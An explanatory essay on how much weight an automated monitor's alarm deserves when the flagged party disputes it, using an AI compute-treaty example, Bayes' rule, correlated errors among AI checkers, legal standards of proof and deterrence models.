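# When an automated monitor's alarm is credible enough to act on against a party that contests it

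## What lies between an alarm and an action

Governments, companies and international bodies use automated systems to detect rule-breaking. Software flags benefit claims that look fraudulent, seismic stations detect tremors that might be nuclear tests, and cameras scan schools for guns. A newer field, compute verification, would check that the owners of AI chips and data centres use them as an agreement or rule requires. All such systems make mistakes, and the person, company or state flagged will often say the alarm is wrong. Somebody then has to decide whether to act on it anyway, how far to go, and what the flagged party may examine first.

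Arms controllers faced part of this problem long ago. In a RAND memorandum, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), the American strategist Fred Iklé pointed out that the risk of detection will not deter a cheat who expects to gain more from cheating than he will lose from the response. Iklé, who returned to the question the following year in an article called "After detection—what?", was mostly worried about whether injured states would respond to a violation they had discovered. When the accused contests the alarm, the first question is whether anyone has discovered a violation at all.

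### An invented case

Suppose a treaty forbids training an AI model with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations that a chip performs. The figure comes from the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Inspectors have fitted electricity meters to the 1,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips in a data centre. Software reads the meters, estimates how much computing the chips did, and after thirty days reports a probable training run of 1.28 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The owner says there was no such run.

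The software is a monitor, an automated system that watches activity and reports suspected breaches. Its report is an alarm. The owner is the accused, the party that would bear any action that follows. Nobody has yet made a finding, which is a formal decision by an authorized body that a breach occurred.

The figure of 1.28 × 10²⁴ FLOP assumes that the chips ran at half their theoretical maximum. An H100 can do at most 989 trillion operations a second in the number format that the draft treaty uses as its standard, so 1,000 of them running at that rate for thirty days could do about 2.56 × 10²⁴. Real training never reaches that maximum, but it commonly reaches about half, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a long survey of ways to check such rules. If the owner's engineers managed only 35 percent, the chips did 0.90 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is legal. If the meters cannot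 distinguish between those two levels of efficiency, the alarm rests on an assumption about how good the engineers are. The survey warns that an honest owner who falls short of the assumed efficiency may be unable to account for computing that never took place.

### Four claims and four denials

Concluding from the alarm that the owner broke the limit means accepting four claims, any of which the owner can deny: the meters recorded a signal, a big training run caused it, this owner was responsible for the run, and the run broke a rule.

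A party that says "your meter is wrong" is denying that the signal exists. The meter may have drifted, the readings may have come from the building next door, or someone may have altered the log. The relevant evidence is the raw log, the calibration record, the seals on the casing and, best of all, a second meter.

A party that says "The meter is right, but that was a weather simulation" accepts the signal but disputes its cause, as does a party that makes the argument about efficiency. Resolving this kind of dispute takes evidence of what the chips were running, and more meters would add little. One method in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* is to re-run randomly chosen parts of the work that the owner declares and check whether the results match.

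A state may admit that someone trained a model on its territory but deny that it did so itself. Settling who trained it then depends on rental contracts, login records and interviews with staff. Even if the denial is true, the state could be in breach over a private company's run that it knew nothing about, because the draft treaty obliges each state to prevent forbidden development inside its borders.

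The last denial is "we did it, and the rules permit it". The parties agree on what physically happened but disagree about whether the treaty allows it. The draft treaty sets a stricter limit, 10²³ FLOP, for further training of an existing model, and applies that limit to all training of models older than the treaty. A run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP is therefore either well within the rules or five times over the limit, depending on when the model was first made, which an electricity meter cannot show.

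People easily confuse these claims, as a current dispute shows. In February 2026 the United States accused China of a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs the worldwide network of stations that watch for such tests. Its head, Robert Floyd, said in a statement on 6 February that the network had detected no event that day "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion". Eleven days later, the CTBTO reported that the network had detected two very small seismic events, twelve seconds apart. This did not retract the earlier statement, which was about the cause of any signal, not whether there was one. Both events were far below the size, roughly 500 tonnes of TNT, at which the network can identify a nuclear explosion, so Floyd would not assign a cause from that data alone.

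The US official Christopher Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that the event was anything but an explosion, and said that the data did not fit mining blasts, according to The Annapurna Express' *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test*. Even if he is right, the explosion need not have been nuclear. The United States itself set off chemical explosives underground in September 2026, as Singh (2026) reported in *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast*. It did so to get better at detecting "decoupled" tests, the kind it accuses China of, in which a large cavity muffles the shock. China calls the accusation "entirely unfounded", but it could be denying that there was any explosion or only that there was a nuclear one. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, sets out three possibilities: the event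 was too small for the network, the analysts missed it, or there was no event.

Responsibility is easy to assign in this case because few parties other than the Chinese state could set off a nuclear device at China's own test site. It is harder to establish whether a test would break a rule, since the test-ban treaty is not in force and China has signed but not ratified it, as Ammon News notes in *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test*.

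Forensic scientists have worked out the same separation in detail and call it the "hierarchy of propositions". *Bayesian Hierarchical Random Effects Models in Forensic Science* gives four levels: sub-source and source (whose blood is this?), activity (did the defendant hit the victim?) and offence (is the defendant guilty?). In an example from *Forensic trace DNA analysis to answer activity-level questions*, your DNA is on the handle of a knife used in a stabbing. You accept that the DNA is yours, but say you shook hands with the person who did it. A better DNA match would not rebut that explanation, because it would only confirm whose DNA it is.

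The parallel is loose, because a forensic scientist usually asks whose trace it is before asking what that person did, while a monitor tends to detect an event and people then have to work out who caused it. But the limits on who may draw which conclusions still apply. According to *A Review of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems*, the court decides guilt and the scientist offers no opinion on it. *Evaluation of Forensic DNA Traces When Propositions of Interest Relate to Activities* warns that a court risks a miscarriage of justice if it mistakes evidence about whose trace it is for evidence about what happened. By the same reasoning, a monitor that has measured only electricity should not issue alarms headed "treaty violation".

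### Who has to be convinced

The people who run the monitor decide first whether an alarm goes any further. They know how the system usually behaves, and a glance at the raw data may be enough for them. A court or governing body needs more, because it has to follow its own rules about evidence and normally has to hear the other side.

The body that rules on an alarm may include the accused party. The draft treaty gives findings to an Executive Council that would at first consist of the United States and China, and the council takes its proactive decisions by consensus. A finding against either country would therefore seem to need that country's vote.

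A state that accuses another of a violation may also have to persuade third parties, including allies, other treaty members and the public. Iklé thought that evidence of a violation must impress the public as "authoritative and impartial". Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, describes cases where American evidence did not. In the 1980s the Reagan administration failed to win support for its "Yellow Rain" charge that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. In the 1990s the Clinton administration bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan and apparently could not persuade critics that the plant had anything to do with weapons. Roberts also points out that some governments find it more convenient to dispute the evidence than to join sanctions, so a failure to persuade does not prove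 that the evidence was weak.

Trying to convince the accused is useful even though they usually know the truth already. An innocent owner who learns what the alarm is based on can often clear it up in an afternoon by producing the weather model, and a guilty one who sees that the evidence is solid has a reason to settle.

Evidence that satisfies one of these audiences can be useless to another. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that a compliance test might reveal only a yes or no, to protect trade secrets. Inspectors who helped build the test may accept a "no", but an outside government has only the inspectors' word for the result and can't see how the test produced it.

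### Four rates that all sound like accuracy

How much weight any of these people should give an alarm depends partly on the monitor's record, which is often described in ambiguous terms. For example, "99 percent accurate" could refer to several quantities, each with a different starting point.

The detection rate is the share of real breaches that set off an alarm. The false-alarm rate is the share of innocent cases that set one off. The base rate is the share of all monitored cases that are real breaches, and it does not depend on the monitor. The confirmation rate is the share of alarms that turn out to be correct.

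Vendors tend to quote the detection rate, but the owner of the data centre cares about the confirmation rate, the share of alarms that turn out to be real breaches. If real breaches are rare enough, that share can be low even when the false-alarm rate is tiny.

A rate also holds only for the kind of event it was measured on. The CTBTO points out that its network detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea declared. That record is impressive, but it is very little evidence of how well the network detects explosions under 500 tonnes, which are outside its operating range (the kinds and sizes of event for which someone has shown that a monitor works).

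### Burden and standard of proof

If the inspectors and the owner still can't establish what the chips were doing after a month of argument, the burden of proof decides who loses. In a criminal trial, the prosecution bears that burden, so an unsettled question means an acquittal. Verification schemes can implicitly place it on the accused party instead. Under the compute accounting in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, the owner has to account for all the work the chips could have done, and a gap counts against the owner. The draft treaty does something similar for motive by presuming that anyone who develops AI without authorisation and over the limits is trying to build superintelligence.

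The standard of proof is how sure the decision-maker must be before acting. It is separate from the burden of proof, but ordinary usage mixes them up. EBSCO's *Burden of proof* explains that a criminal jury acquitted O. J. Simpson of murder, while he was found liable for the same deaths in a civil case, because the civil case had a less stringent "burden", where the strictly correct term is "standard".

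The Congressional Research Service's *Standards of Proof in Federal Criminal Law* (2026) defines the levels of proof that American courts usually apply. Reasonable suspicion, the lowest, requires specific facts that an officer can put into words, not just a hunch. In one case an officer stopped two airport travellers because they carried similar bags, stood apart in the queue and kept glancing at each other. The Supreme Court held that these facts did not make the officer's suspicion reasonable at the time, even though the stop turned up cocaine. Probable cause, the standard for an arrest, is somewhat higher and requires a "fair probability" of crime.

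The balance of probabilities, which American lawyers call the preponderance of the evidence, means more likely than not. Clear and convincing evidence makes a fact highly probable. Proof beyond reasonable doubt, the criminal standard, leaves the court firmly convinced, though not absolutely certain, and the prosecution must meet it for every element of the offence. By analogy, a strong case on three of the four claims about the data centre would not make up for a weak one on the fourth.

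Judges disagree about the level of certainty each of these names stands for. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) reports a survey in which American trial judges expressed the standards as percentages. Their answers varied widely for reasonable suspicion and for probable cause. They also gave probable cause and preponderance nearly the same number, although the law treats probable cause as the lower of the two. In an older survey, about a third of judges put proof beyond a reasonable doubt at 100 percent certainty, a third at 90 or 95, and a third at 80.

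### The scale of actions

How sure one must be before responding to an alarm depends on the response. From mildest to most severe, the options are to ask questions, inspect, suspend, penalise and use force.

Asking for an explanation imposes little burden. Under the draft treaty, an accused state must acknowledge a query within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this provision, allows ten days for the explanation. Inspection can also begin with less intrusive steps. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes first checking the suspicious site more often and interviewing more of its staff, and only later letting outsiders read the owner's code.

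A suspension, which the survey calls a precautionary pause, means switching off some or all of the accused's chips during the investigation. It is not meant as a punishment, though an owner who loses a month's revenue may experience it as one. Penalties, such as sanctions or the surrender of hardware, normally follow a finding. The survey suggests an exception for ambiguous cases, where partial penalties would prevent anyone from committing small, deniable violations that add up to a large one. That would deter some cheats but sometimes punish the innocent.

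Asking and inspecting are worth doing because they produce new evidence, which the stronger measures mostly don't. But the result of a check has to determine what happens next. On 20 October 2025, an AI camera system at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged a gun at 7:04 pm. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), human reviewers cancelled the alarm within two minutes. At 7:17 the principal reported it to the school's police officer anyway, and the officer called the local precinct. Police arrived at 7:23 and pointed a gun at a student who had been holding a bag of Doritos. CNN reported that he told a local station he had wondered whether he was about to die. School officials said the camera system was working as intended, according to The Baltimore Banner. They had a point in a narrow sense, since the design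 relies on people to catch false alarms and the reviewers had caught this one.

Force is the most severe response, yet the draft treaty lets a single state sabotage, seize or bomb another's AI hardware on "credible evidence" alone, and the Executive Council reviews the attack afterwards. The council, by contrast, must find a violation before it can impose even extra monitoring as a remedy. The draft says force should be a last resort and, except in emergencies, should come after measures such as sanctions. It also sets short deadlines to encourage states to wait for a ruling, but it does not require them to wait, and none of its twenty definitions covers "credible evidence".

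## How likely it is that a flagged party is in breach

Whether an alarm counts as "credible evidence" under a treaty must depend partly on how likely a breach is once the alarm has gone off. That probability depends on how common breaches are as well as on how accurate the monitor is.

Suppose a monitor watches 10,000 parties, 10 of which are in breach. Its detection rate is 95 percent and its false-alarm rate is 1 percent, so on average it flags 9.5 of the 10 parties in breach and 99.9 of the 9,990 compliant ones. About 9.5 of the 109 alarms are correct, so if all you know about a party is that this monitor flagged it, the chance that it is in breach is about 9 percent.

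### Bayes' rule

The general form of this calculation is Bayes' rule. Write P(breach | alarm) for the probability of a breach given an alarm. There are two ways to work out the probability that a party is both flagged and in breach, and they must agree:

P(alarm) × P(breach | alarm) = P(breach) × P(alarm | breach)

The same goes for innocent parties:

P(alarm) × P(innocent | alarm) = P(innocent) × P(alarm | innocent)

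Dividing the first line by the second gets rid of P(alarm):

P(breach | alarm) / P(innocent | alarm) = [P(breach) / P(innocent)] × [P(alarm | breach) / P(alarm | innocent)]

The odds of a breach after the alarm equal the prior odds (the odds before taking the alarm into account) times the likelihood ratio. The prior odds here are 10 to 9,990, or 1 to 999. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the alarm is if there was a breach than if there was none, which is 95 percent divided by 1 percent, or 95. The new odds are 95 to 999, which is a probability of 95/(95 + 999), or 8.7 percent, as before.

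The alarm is strong evidence. It makes a breach 87 times as probable as it was before, but a breach was very improbable to begin with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) distinguishes the strength of evidence from the resulting probability, and describes two fallacies that come from confusing them. One, the "defense attorney's fallacy", is to dismiss a match as worthless because many innocent people would match too. A data-centre owner makes this mistake by arguing that an alarm should be ignored because most alarms are wrong.

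### The prosecutor's fallacy

The prosecutor's fallacy is to mistake P(alarm | innocent) for P(innocent | alarm). Someone who commits it reads a false-alarm rate of 1 percent as a 1 percent chance that the flagged party is innocent, when in the example that chance is 91 percent.

The best-known case is the trial of Janet and Malcolm Collins for a 1964 robbery in Los Angeles. A mathematician multiplied together the frequencies of features such as a beard, a moustache, a blonde woman's ponytail and a yellow convertible, and concluded that a random couple had a 1 in 12 million chance of having them all. The jury convicted the Collinses, but the Supreme Court of California reversed the conviction. The multiplication was wrong because men with beards often have moustaches. Even if the figure had been correct, it would have been the chance that a random couple matched, not the chance that the Collinses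 were innocent. If their prior probability of guilt was 1 in 6 million, the match would raise it only to about 70 percent. Prosecutors still confuse the chance of a match with the chance of innocence. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) describes a recent case, with the details altered for privacy.

Police statistics on facial recognition can be misread in the same way. London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces in a year and reported a false-alert rate of 0.0003 percent (Jacques, 2025, *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report*). Of the 2,077 alerts, 10 were false, or about 0.5 percent. That is still very good, but it is well over a thousand times the reported rate, which is a share of all faces scanned.

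The railway police had a similar false-alert rate and a much worse result. They scanned over 330,000 faces at London stations and got one false alert and no correct ones, according to the campaign group Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). One alert is a tiny sample, but a pilot in Croydon, south London, also produced a single false alert, from 470,000 faces, and led to more than 170 arrests, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. The false-alert rate doesn't measure how many wanted people walk past or how many of them the cameras recognise, which together determine the number of correct alerts.

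### A second check that repeats the first one's mistakes

The obvious remedy for a 9 percent confirmation rate is a second check. Suppose the second check has a detection rate of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 2 percent, a likelihood ratio of 45. If its errors are independent of the first monitor's, it would flag 8.55 of the 9.5 guilty parties and 2 of the 99.9 innocent ones among the 109 already flagged. A party that fails both checks is then about 81 percent likely to be in breach.

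If the second check repeats half of the first monitor's false alarms, it still confirms the alarms against 8.55 guilty parties, but also those against about 50 innocent ones, and the probability of a breach reaches only about 15 percent. Among parties that the first monitor has flagged, the second check's likelihood ratio is 90 percent divided by 50 percent, or 1.8.

Testing the second check on its own would not reveal how often it repeats the first monitor's mistakes. It would wrongly flag about 200 of the 9,990 innocent parties, so its vendor could truthfully advertise a false-alarm rate of 2 percent. But the first monitor also wrongly flagged 50 of those 200.

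How much the errors have to overlap to do this damage follows from a formula in Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. If two checkers have error rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the probability that both err on the same case is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two monitors have false alarm rates of 1 and 2 percent, a correlation of 0.34 between their errors is enough for the second to repeat half of the first one's false alarms. If their errors were independent, both would flag the same innocent case 0.02 percent of the time, and the correlation raises that to 0.5 percent. For a given correlation, the rarer each monitor's false alarms are, the larger the share of joint false alarms that comes from correlation rather than chance.

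Errors by different AI models commonly have correlations of about that size. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of models judge the same true and false claims, using simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity. With one type of classifier, the errors had a correlation of 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. If those figures also applied to monitors with much rarer errors, which is a big assumption, a second monitor from the same family would bring the probability of a breach in the worked example to about 14 percent, and one from a different family would bring it to about 18 percent. If the errors were independent, the probability would be 81 percent.

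Adding more monitors doesn't help much either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The nine gave about as much information as two independent votes. When they all agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99 percent of the time. (The "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people, who sometimes disagreed a lot, so a few of the errors may be defensible readings.)

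Shared training is one likely reason that different models' errors are correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies, and suggests overlapping training data, similar fine-tuning and similar architecture as causes. Those correlations probably overstate the problem, since a surprising event makes all forecasters wrong in the same direction, even those with nothing in common.

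A shared vendor is another cause of shared errors, but products sold under different names can share errors too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent for random guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer shared 99.87 percent of their wrong answers, although neither company had publicly stated any connection.

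The simplest reason for two checks to make the same mistakes is that they share data. In the data-centre case, a second program that reads the same electricity meters will repeat any error that comes from the meters. A second set of meters fixes that, but if both programs assume that the chips run at half their maximum, both will overestimate the computing done by an owner with inefficient engineers. Re-running a sample of the owner's declared work doesn't use that assumption, so it could be the better second check even with worse error rates. An independent check with a detection rate of only 60 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent would raise the probability of a breach from 9 percent to 53 percent, far more than the more accurate check that repeats half of the first one's mistakes.

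### Searching many parties or many signals

The first monitor produced 99.9 false alarms because it checked 9,990 innocent parties. If inspectors had used it only on a party they already thought 50 percent likely to be in breach, an alarm would have made them 99 percent sure. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) makes the same comparison for a hypothetical lie detector. Someone who fails the test has an 81 percent chance of being deceptive if they come from a group of criminal suspects of whom half are guilty, but only a 0.4 percent chance if they come from a group of employees of whom 1 in 1,000 is deceptive.

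Checking the same party repeatedly has a similar effect. If a meter gives a false alarm on 0.1 percent of its hourly readings and the errors are independent, an innocent owner has a 51 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a thirty-day month. A false-alarm rate therefore can't be interpreted unless the reader knows whether it is per reading, per party or per year.

Searching many signals is more misleading, because a long list of coincidences looks like strong evidence. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, imagines a system that monitors 1,000 signals, where an innocent person has a 0.5 percent chance of matching each one. The probability that such a person matches 15 signals chosen in advance is about 3 × 10⁻³⁵. But the average person matches five of the 1,000 by chance, so a system that flags anyone who matches *any* 15 would flag about 226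 people in a city of a million innocent people. By the same formula, doubling the number of signals to 2,000 without raising the threshold would flag more than 80,000.

An alarm found by searching isn't necessarily weak evidence. Forensic scientists have argued about this for decades, and the case of John Puckett illustrates the dispute. A search of 338,000 DNA profiles found that only his matched traces from a rape in 1972. The expert witness said that about 1 in 1.1 million men would match by chance. The defence's expert followed a 1996 recommendation by the National Research Council, multiplied that figure by the size of the database, and got roughly one in three. Critics of this method reply that one in three is the chance of a coincidental match with *somebody* in the database, but the court needs to know whether Puckett left the traces. The search also ruled out everyone else in the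 database, which if anything strengthens the case against him.

Bayes' rule supports the critics, but the case against Puckett is still not strong. Suppose a million men were equally likely to have left the traces. If the police had tested only Puckett and found a match, he would be about 52 percent likely to be the source. Testing the whole database and finding only him raises that to about 62 percent. A cold hit (a match with no other evidence behind it) is weak because nothing else has raised the prior probability that the person is the source. The critics' argument also requires chance matches to be rare enough for a search to identify one person, which they are not in Pollanen's city, where 226 innocent people match.

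### Moving the threshold

Most monitors produce a score, and someone decides how high it must be to count as an alarm. The National Research Council works through an example with three thresholds for a lie detector used on 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. The lowest threshold catches 8 spies and flags 1,598 innocent people. The middle one catches 5 spies and flags 340 innocent people, and the highest catches 2 and flags 39.

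Moving from the lenient setting to the middle one adds about 100 false alarms for each extra spy caught, and moving from the middle one to the suspicious one adds about 420. Whether 420 is acceptable depends on how much harm a missed spy does and what happens to the people flagged. It might be if they only face a short interview, but it clearly isn't if they lose their jobs.

The percentage of correct results doesn't show this choice. The lenient setting classifies 99.5 percent of the employees correctly but misses eight of the ten spies. A machine that never flagged anybody would classify 99.9 percent correctly.

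A likelihood ratio of 95 is an average over all scores above the threshold. A score just above the threshold is normally weaker evidence of a breach than one far above it, so operators should pass on the score along with the alarm.

### When nobody knows the base rate

The worked example's figure of 10 parties in breach per 10,000 was an assumption. Real breaches are usually hidden, and counting only the ones the monitor caught leaves out those it missed.

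Random audits are the best source for estimating how common breaches are. An authority picks parties by lottery, whether or not the monitor has flagged them, and investigates each one thoroughly. If it audits 300 and finds no breach, it can be 95 percent confident that the true breach rate is below about 1 percent. Lowering that limit to 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean audits, which is impossible if a treaty covers only a few dozen data centres. Audits also count only the breaches that auditors can find.

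A pilot can produce an estimate without audits, from the share of parties that the monitor flags:

base rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, the monitor flags 1.094 percent of parties, and the formula correctly gives 0.1 percent as the share in breach. But if the false-alarm rate were 1.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the same number of alarms would be consistent with no breaches. When breaches are rare, it is safer to investigate every alarm in the pilot and count how many were right. Even then, the share of correct alarms may differ elsewhere, as the difference between Croydon and the railway stations suggests.

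When the base rate is unknown, people can often agree on a range. The National Research Council says that nobody ever knows the true base rate in screening, but that the rate of major security threats in American security agencies is almost certainly far below 1 percent. A range is sometimes enough for a decision. In a paternity case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, a man matched on a genetic test that only 1 in 1,121 unrelated men would match. If the probability that he was the father was above 0.8 percent before the test, the match raised it above 90 percent. The mother's testimony and the other evidence put the earlier probability well above 0.8 percent.

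For the two monitors in the worked example, the base rate matters much more:

| Share of parties in breach | Chance of breach after the first alarm | After both, if errors are independent | After both, if the second repeats half the false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 30% | 1.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 81% | 15% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 98% | 63% |
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 99.8% | 95% |

If nobody can narrow the range, the operators should report the likelihood ratio, a table like this one, and the break-even point, which is the share of parties in breach above which an alarm makes a breach more likely than not. For the first monitor, that share is about 1 in 96. The two sides can then argue about whether a higher share is plausible.

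### Holding a prior against the accused

Some legal scholars object to any use of priors. Courts are supposed to presume innocence, but nobody can say whether that means a prior probability of guilt of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. Worse, if the prior depends on demographic information, innocent people in some groups face a higher risk of conviction than innocent people in other groups on the same evidence.

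One reply is that an expert can report a likelihood ratio without any prior. The expert would say that the alarm is 95 times as probable if the owner broke the limit as if the owner did not. Saying that a breach is 95 times as probable as innocence would be the prosecutor's fallacy again. This division of labour is sensible because the people who run a monitor may know its error rates but have no special knowledge of how many owners cheat.

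But anyone who acts on the alarm relies on a prior, even if they don't state it. An official who treats a likelihood ratio of 95 as showing a probable breach is assuming that more than 1 party in 96 is guilty. The objection is also much stronger against priors based on who the accused is than against one base rate applied to every monitored party. When breaches are rare, that base rate protects the innocent, because leaving it out would make the case against them look stronger than it is.

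Likelihood ratios can also be unfair between groups, because false-alarm rates can differ. In Pollanen's example, people monitored on 2,000 signals would be hundreds of times as likely to set off a false alarm as people monitored on 1,000. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reported that eight of the ten people whom the London police cameras wrongly flagged were black. The police said that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant.

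Choosing the right comparison group can also help the accused. If the data-centre owner was running a weather simulation, the relevant false-alarm rate is the one for innocent owners who run weather simulations. If the monitor flags 10 percent of them, the likelihood ratio is 9.5 instead of 95, and at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 the chance of a breach is just under 1 percent.

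## How much proof each kind of action needs

In the worked example, a party flagged by one monitor has a 9 percent chance of being in breach, and a party that fails two independent checks has an 81 percent chance. Whether either figure justifies acting depends on how much harm would come from acting against an innocent party and from leaving a guilty one alone.

### The cost threshold

The American law professor John Kaplan worked out the relationship in 1968, in an article about how juries decide. Write p for the probability of a breach, C for the cost of acting against an innocent party and M for the cost of missing a real breach. An official who acts runs an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, and one who does nothing runs an expected cost of p × M. Acting is the cheaper choice when

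p × M > (1 − p) × C

which rearranges to

p > C / (C + M)

Suppose that missing an illegal training run does 9 units of harm, and that switching off an innocent owner's chips for a few days does 1. The threshold for a pause is then 1/(1 + 9), or 10 percent. If an irreversible penalty, such as destroying the chips, does 50 units of harm when the owner is innocent, its threshold is 50/(50 + 9), or about 85 percent.

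On these figures, a single alarm puts the probability at 9 percent, which isn't quite enough for a pause. Failing two independent checks is more than enough for a pause but not for the penalty. If the second check repeats half of the first one's false alarms, the probability is only 15 percent, which still justifies a pause.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of C to M. A ratio of 9 to 1 gives a threshold of 90 percent, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests might suit criminal trials. Equal costs give a threshold of 50 percent, the standard in an ordinary civil case. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13 Kaplan, “Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process”*, Kaplan used the same reasoning to explain why American courts require clear and convincing evidence to find fraud or strip someone of citizenship. He also thought the threshold should vary with the crime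 and even with the particular defendant.

It is better to fix one threshold for each kind of action before there is an alarm, while nobody knows whose chips will be at stake. If the threshold varied by defendant, an owner would always say that C is enormous, and a rival state would say the same of M.

With a 10 percent threshold, as many as nine in ten of the owners who suffer a pause could be innocent. That is tolerable only if C is small, and even a pause that everyone calls reversible may do lasting harm. An AI company that falls a month behind its competitors is still behind when the power returns. Keeping pauses short and compensating owners who turn out to be innocent would help keep C near the value that justified the low threshold.

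The formula also leaves out the option of investigating further. At 81 percent, the expected loss is 0.19 × 50 = 9.5 units from penalising and 0.81 × 9 = 7.3 from doing nothing. Doing nothing is better, but an investigation certain to settle the question would be worth up to 7.3 units. A pause makes investigating easier because it limits the damage in the meantime. It also raises the threshold for the penalty. If the pause has prevented most of the harm, so that not penalising a guilty owner would now mean a loss of 3 units instead of 9, the threshold rises from 85 percent to 94.

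The p in the formula is the probability that every part of the accusation is true. If each of the four claims about the data centre is 95 percent likely and they are independent, the probability that all four are true is only 81 percent, which is below the threshold for the penalty. Courts in the English and American tradition arguably treat a case as proved once each element is proved, even if the elements taken together fall short of the standard of proof. Lawyers call this the conjunction paradox, and legal theorists have proposed several ways round it. An official who is weighing the harm from mistakes shouldn't want one, because destroying the chips harms an innocent owner just as much whichever of the four claims was false.

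Some people object to treating the punishment of innocent people as a cost to be weighed. Mario Gunther, a philosopher who defends this kind of threshold, responds by including "justice costs", which depend on how severe the undeserved punishment is and how serious the crime is.

### Why false alarms weaken deterrence

Officials also penalise breaches to discourage further ones. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, starts with passengers on Munich's public transport, who have a reason to buy a ticket if the fare is less than the fine multiplied by the chance of an inspection. This assumes that inspectors never fine anybody who has a ticket. If they sometimes do, passengers who obey the rules also risk a fine.

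Suppose that an alarm leads straight to a penalty. A party that cheats gets its gain but loses, on average, the detection rate times the penalty. A party that complies loses the false-alarm rate times the penalty. Complying is therefore the better choice only if

gain from cheating < (detection rate − false-alarm rate) × penalty

Suppose cheating brings a gain of 1, the penalty is 4, and the monitor detects 50 percent of cheating. With a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, cheating raises a party's expected penalty by 0.45 × 4 = 1.8, which is more than the gain, so cheating doesn't pay. With a false-alarm rate of 30 percent, it raises the expected penalty by only 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, so cheating pays even though the detection rate is the same. A compliant party then expects to lose 1.2, while a cheat expects to lose only 1 after counting the gain. In this example, deterrence fails once the false-alarm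 rate passes 25 percent.

A larger penalty can restore deterrence. With a penalty of 6, cheating adds 1.2 to a party's expected penalty, which is enough to deter it. But compliant parties then lose 1.8 each on average to false alarms, nearly twice what they would have gained by cheating. Some would avoid that risk by not building data centres or not signing the treaty. If the monitor flags compliant parties as often as cheaters, no penalty deters anybody.

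Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, derived the same condition, which goes back to Png (1986), and tested it on 192 students in Milan. Each student could steal €10 from a stranger, and the fine was also €10. When every thief paid the fine and no honest player did, 29 percent stole. The share rose to 81 percent when half of the thieves escaped the fine, and to 87 percent when every thief paid but half of the honest players did too.

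In a second experiment, where each student made a single choice, fining the innocent led to clearly more theft than letting thieves go. In the first case 92 percent stole, compared with 75 percent in the second. Risk aversion explains the gap, because to a student holding €10, losing all of it matters more than gaining another €10. When the experimenters changed the students' starting money to even out what was at stake, the gap disappeared. Error rates of 50 percent are far higher than any monitor should have, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

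There is an important exception. Rizzolli and Stanca cite an argument by Lando that mistakes of identity, where a crime did happen and the authorities blame the wrong person, don't weaken deterrence. The reason is that a thief can be blamed for other people's thefts just as easily as an honest person can, so honesty buys no protection from that risk and loses no value because of it. By this argument, an alarm that mistakes a weather simulation for a training run weakens deterrence, but one that blames an owner for a neighbour's run may not. (It's still unjust.)

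The deterrence condition does not depend on the base rate. The monitor in the worked example has a detection rate of 95 percent and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, so it would deter any party whose gain from a breach was less than 94 percent of the penalty, even though 91 percent of the parties it flags are innocent. A monitor that deters well makes breaches rare, so most of its alarms are false and an alarm alone falls far below the 85 percent threshold. If officials therefore stop penalising flagged parties, the monitor no longer deters breaches.

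The solution is to investigate after an alarm and before any penalty. Deterrence then depends on the error rates of the whole process, and a compliant party that is falsely flagged only has to clear its name. With the earlier monitor, which had a false-alarm rate of 30 percent, if clearing its name means a loss of 0.5 instead of 4, a compliant party loses 0.15 on average. A cheater still loses 1, provided that the investigation doesn't let the guilty go, so even this bad monitor now deters cheating comfortably.

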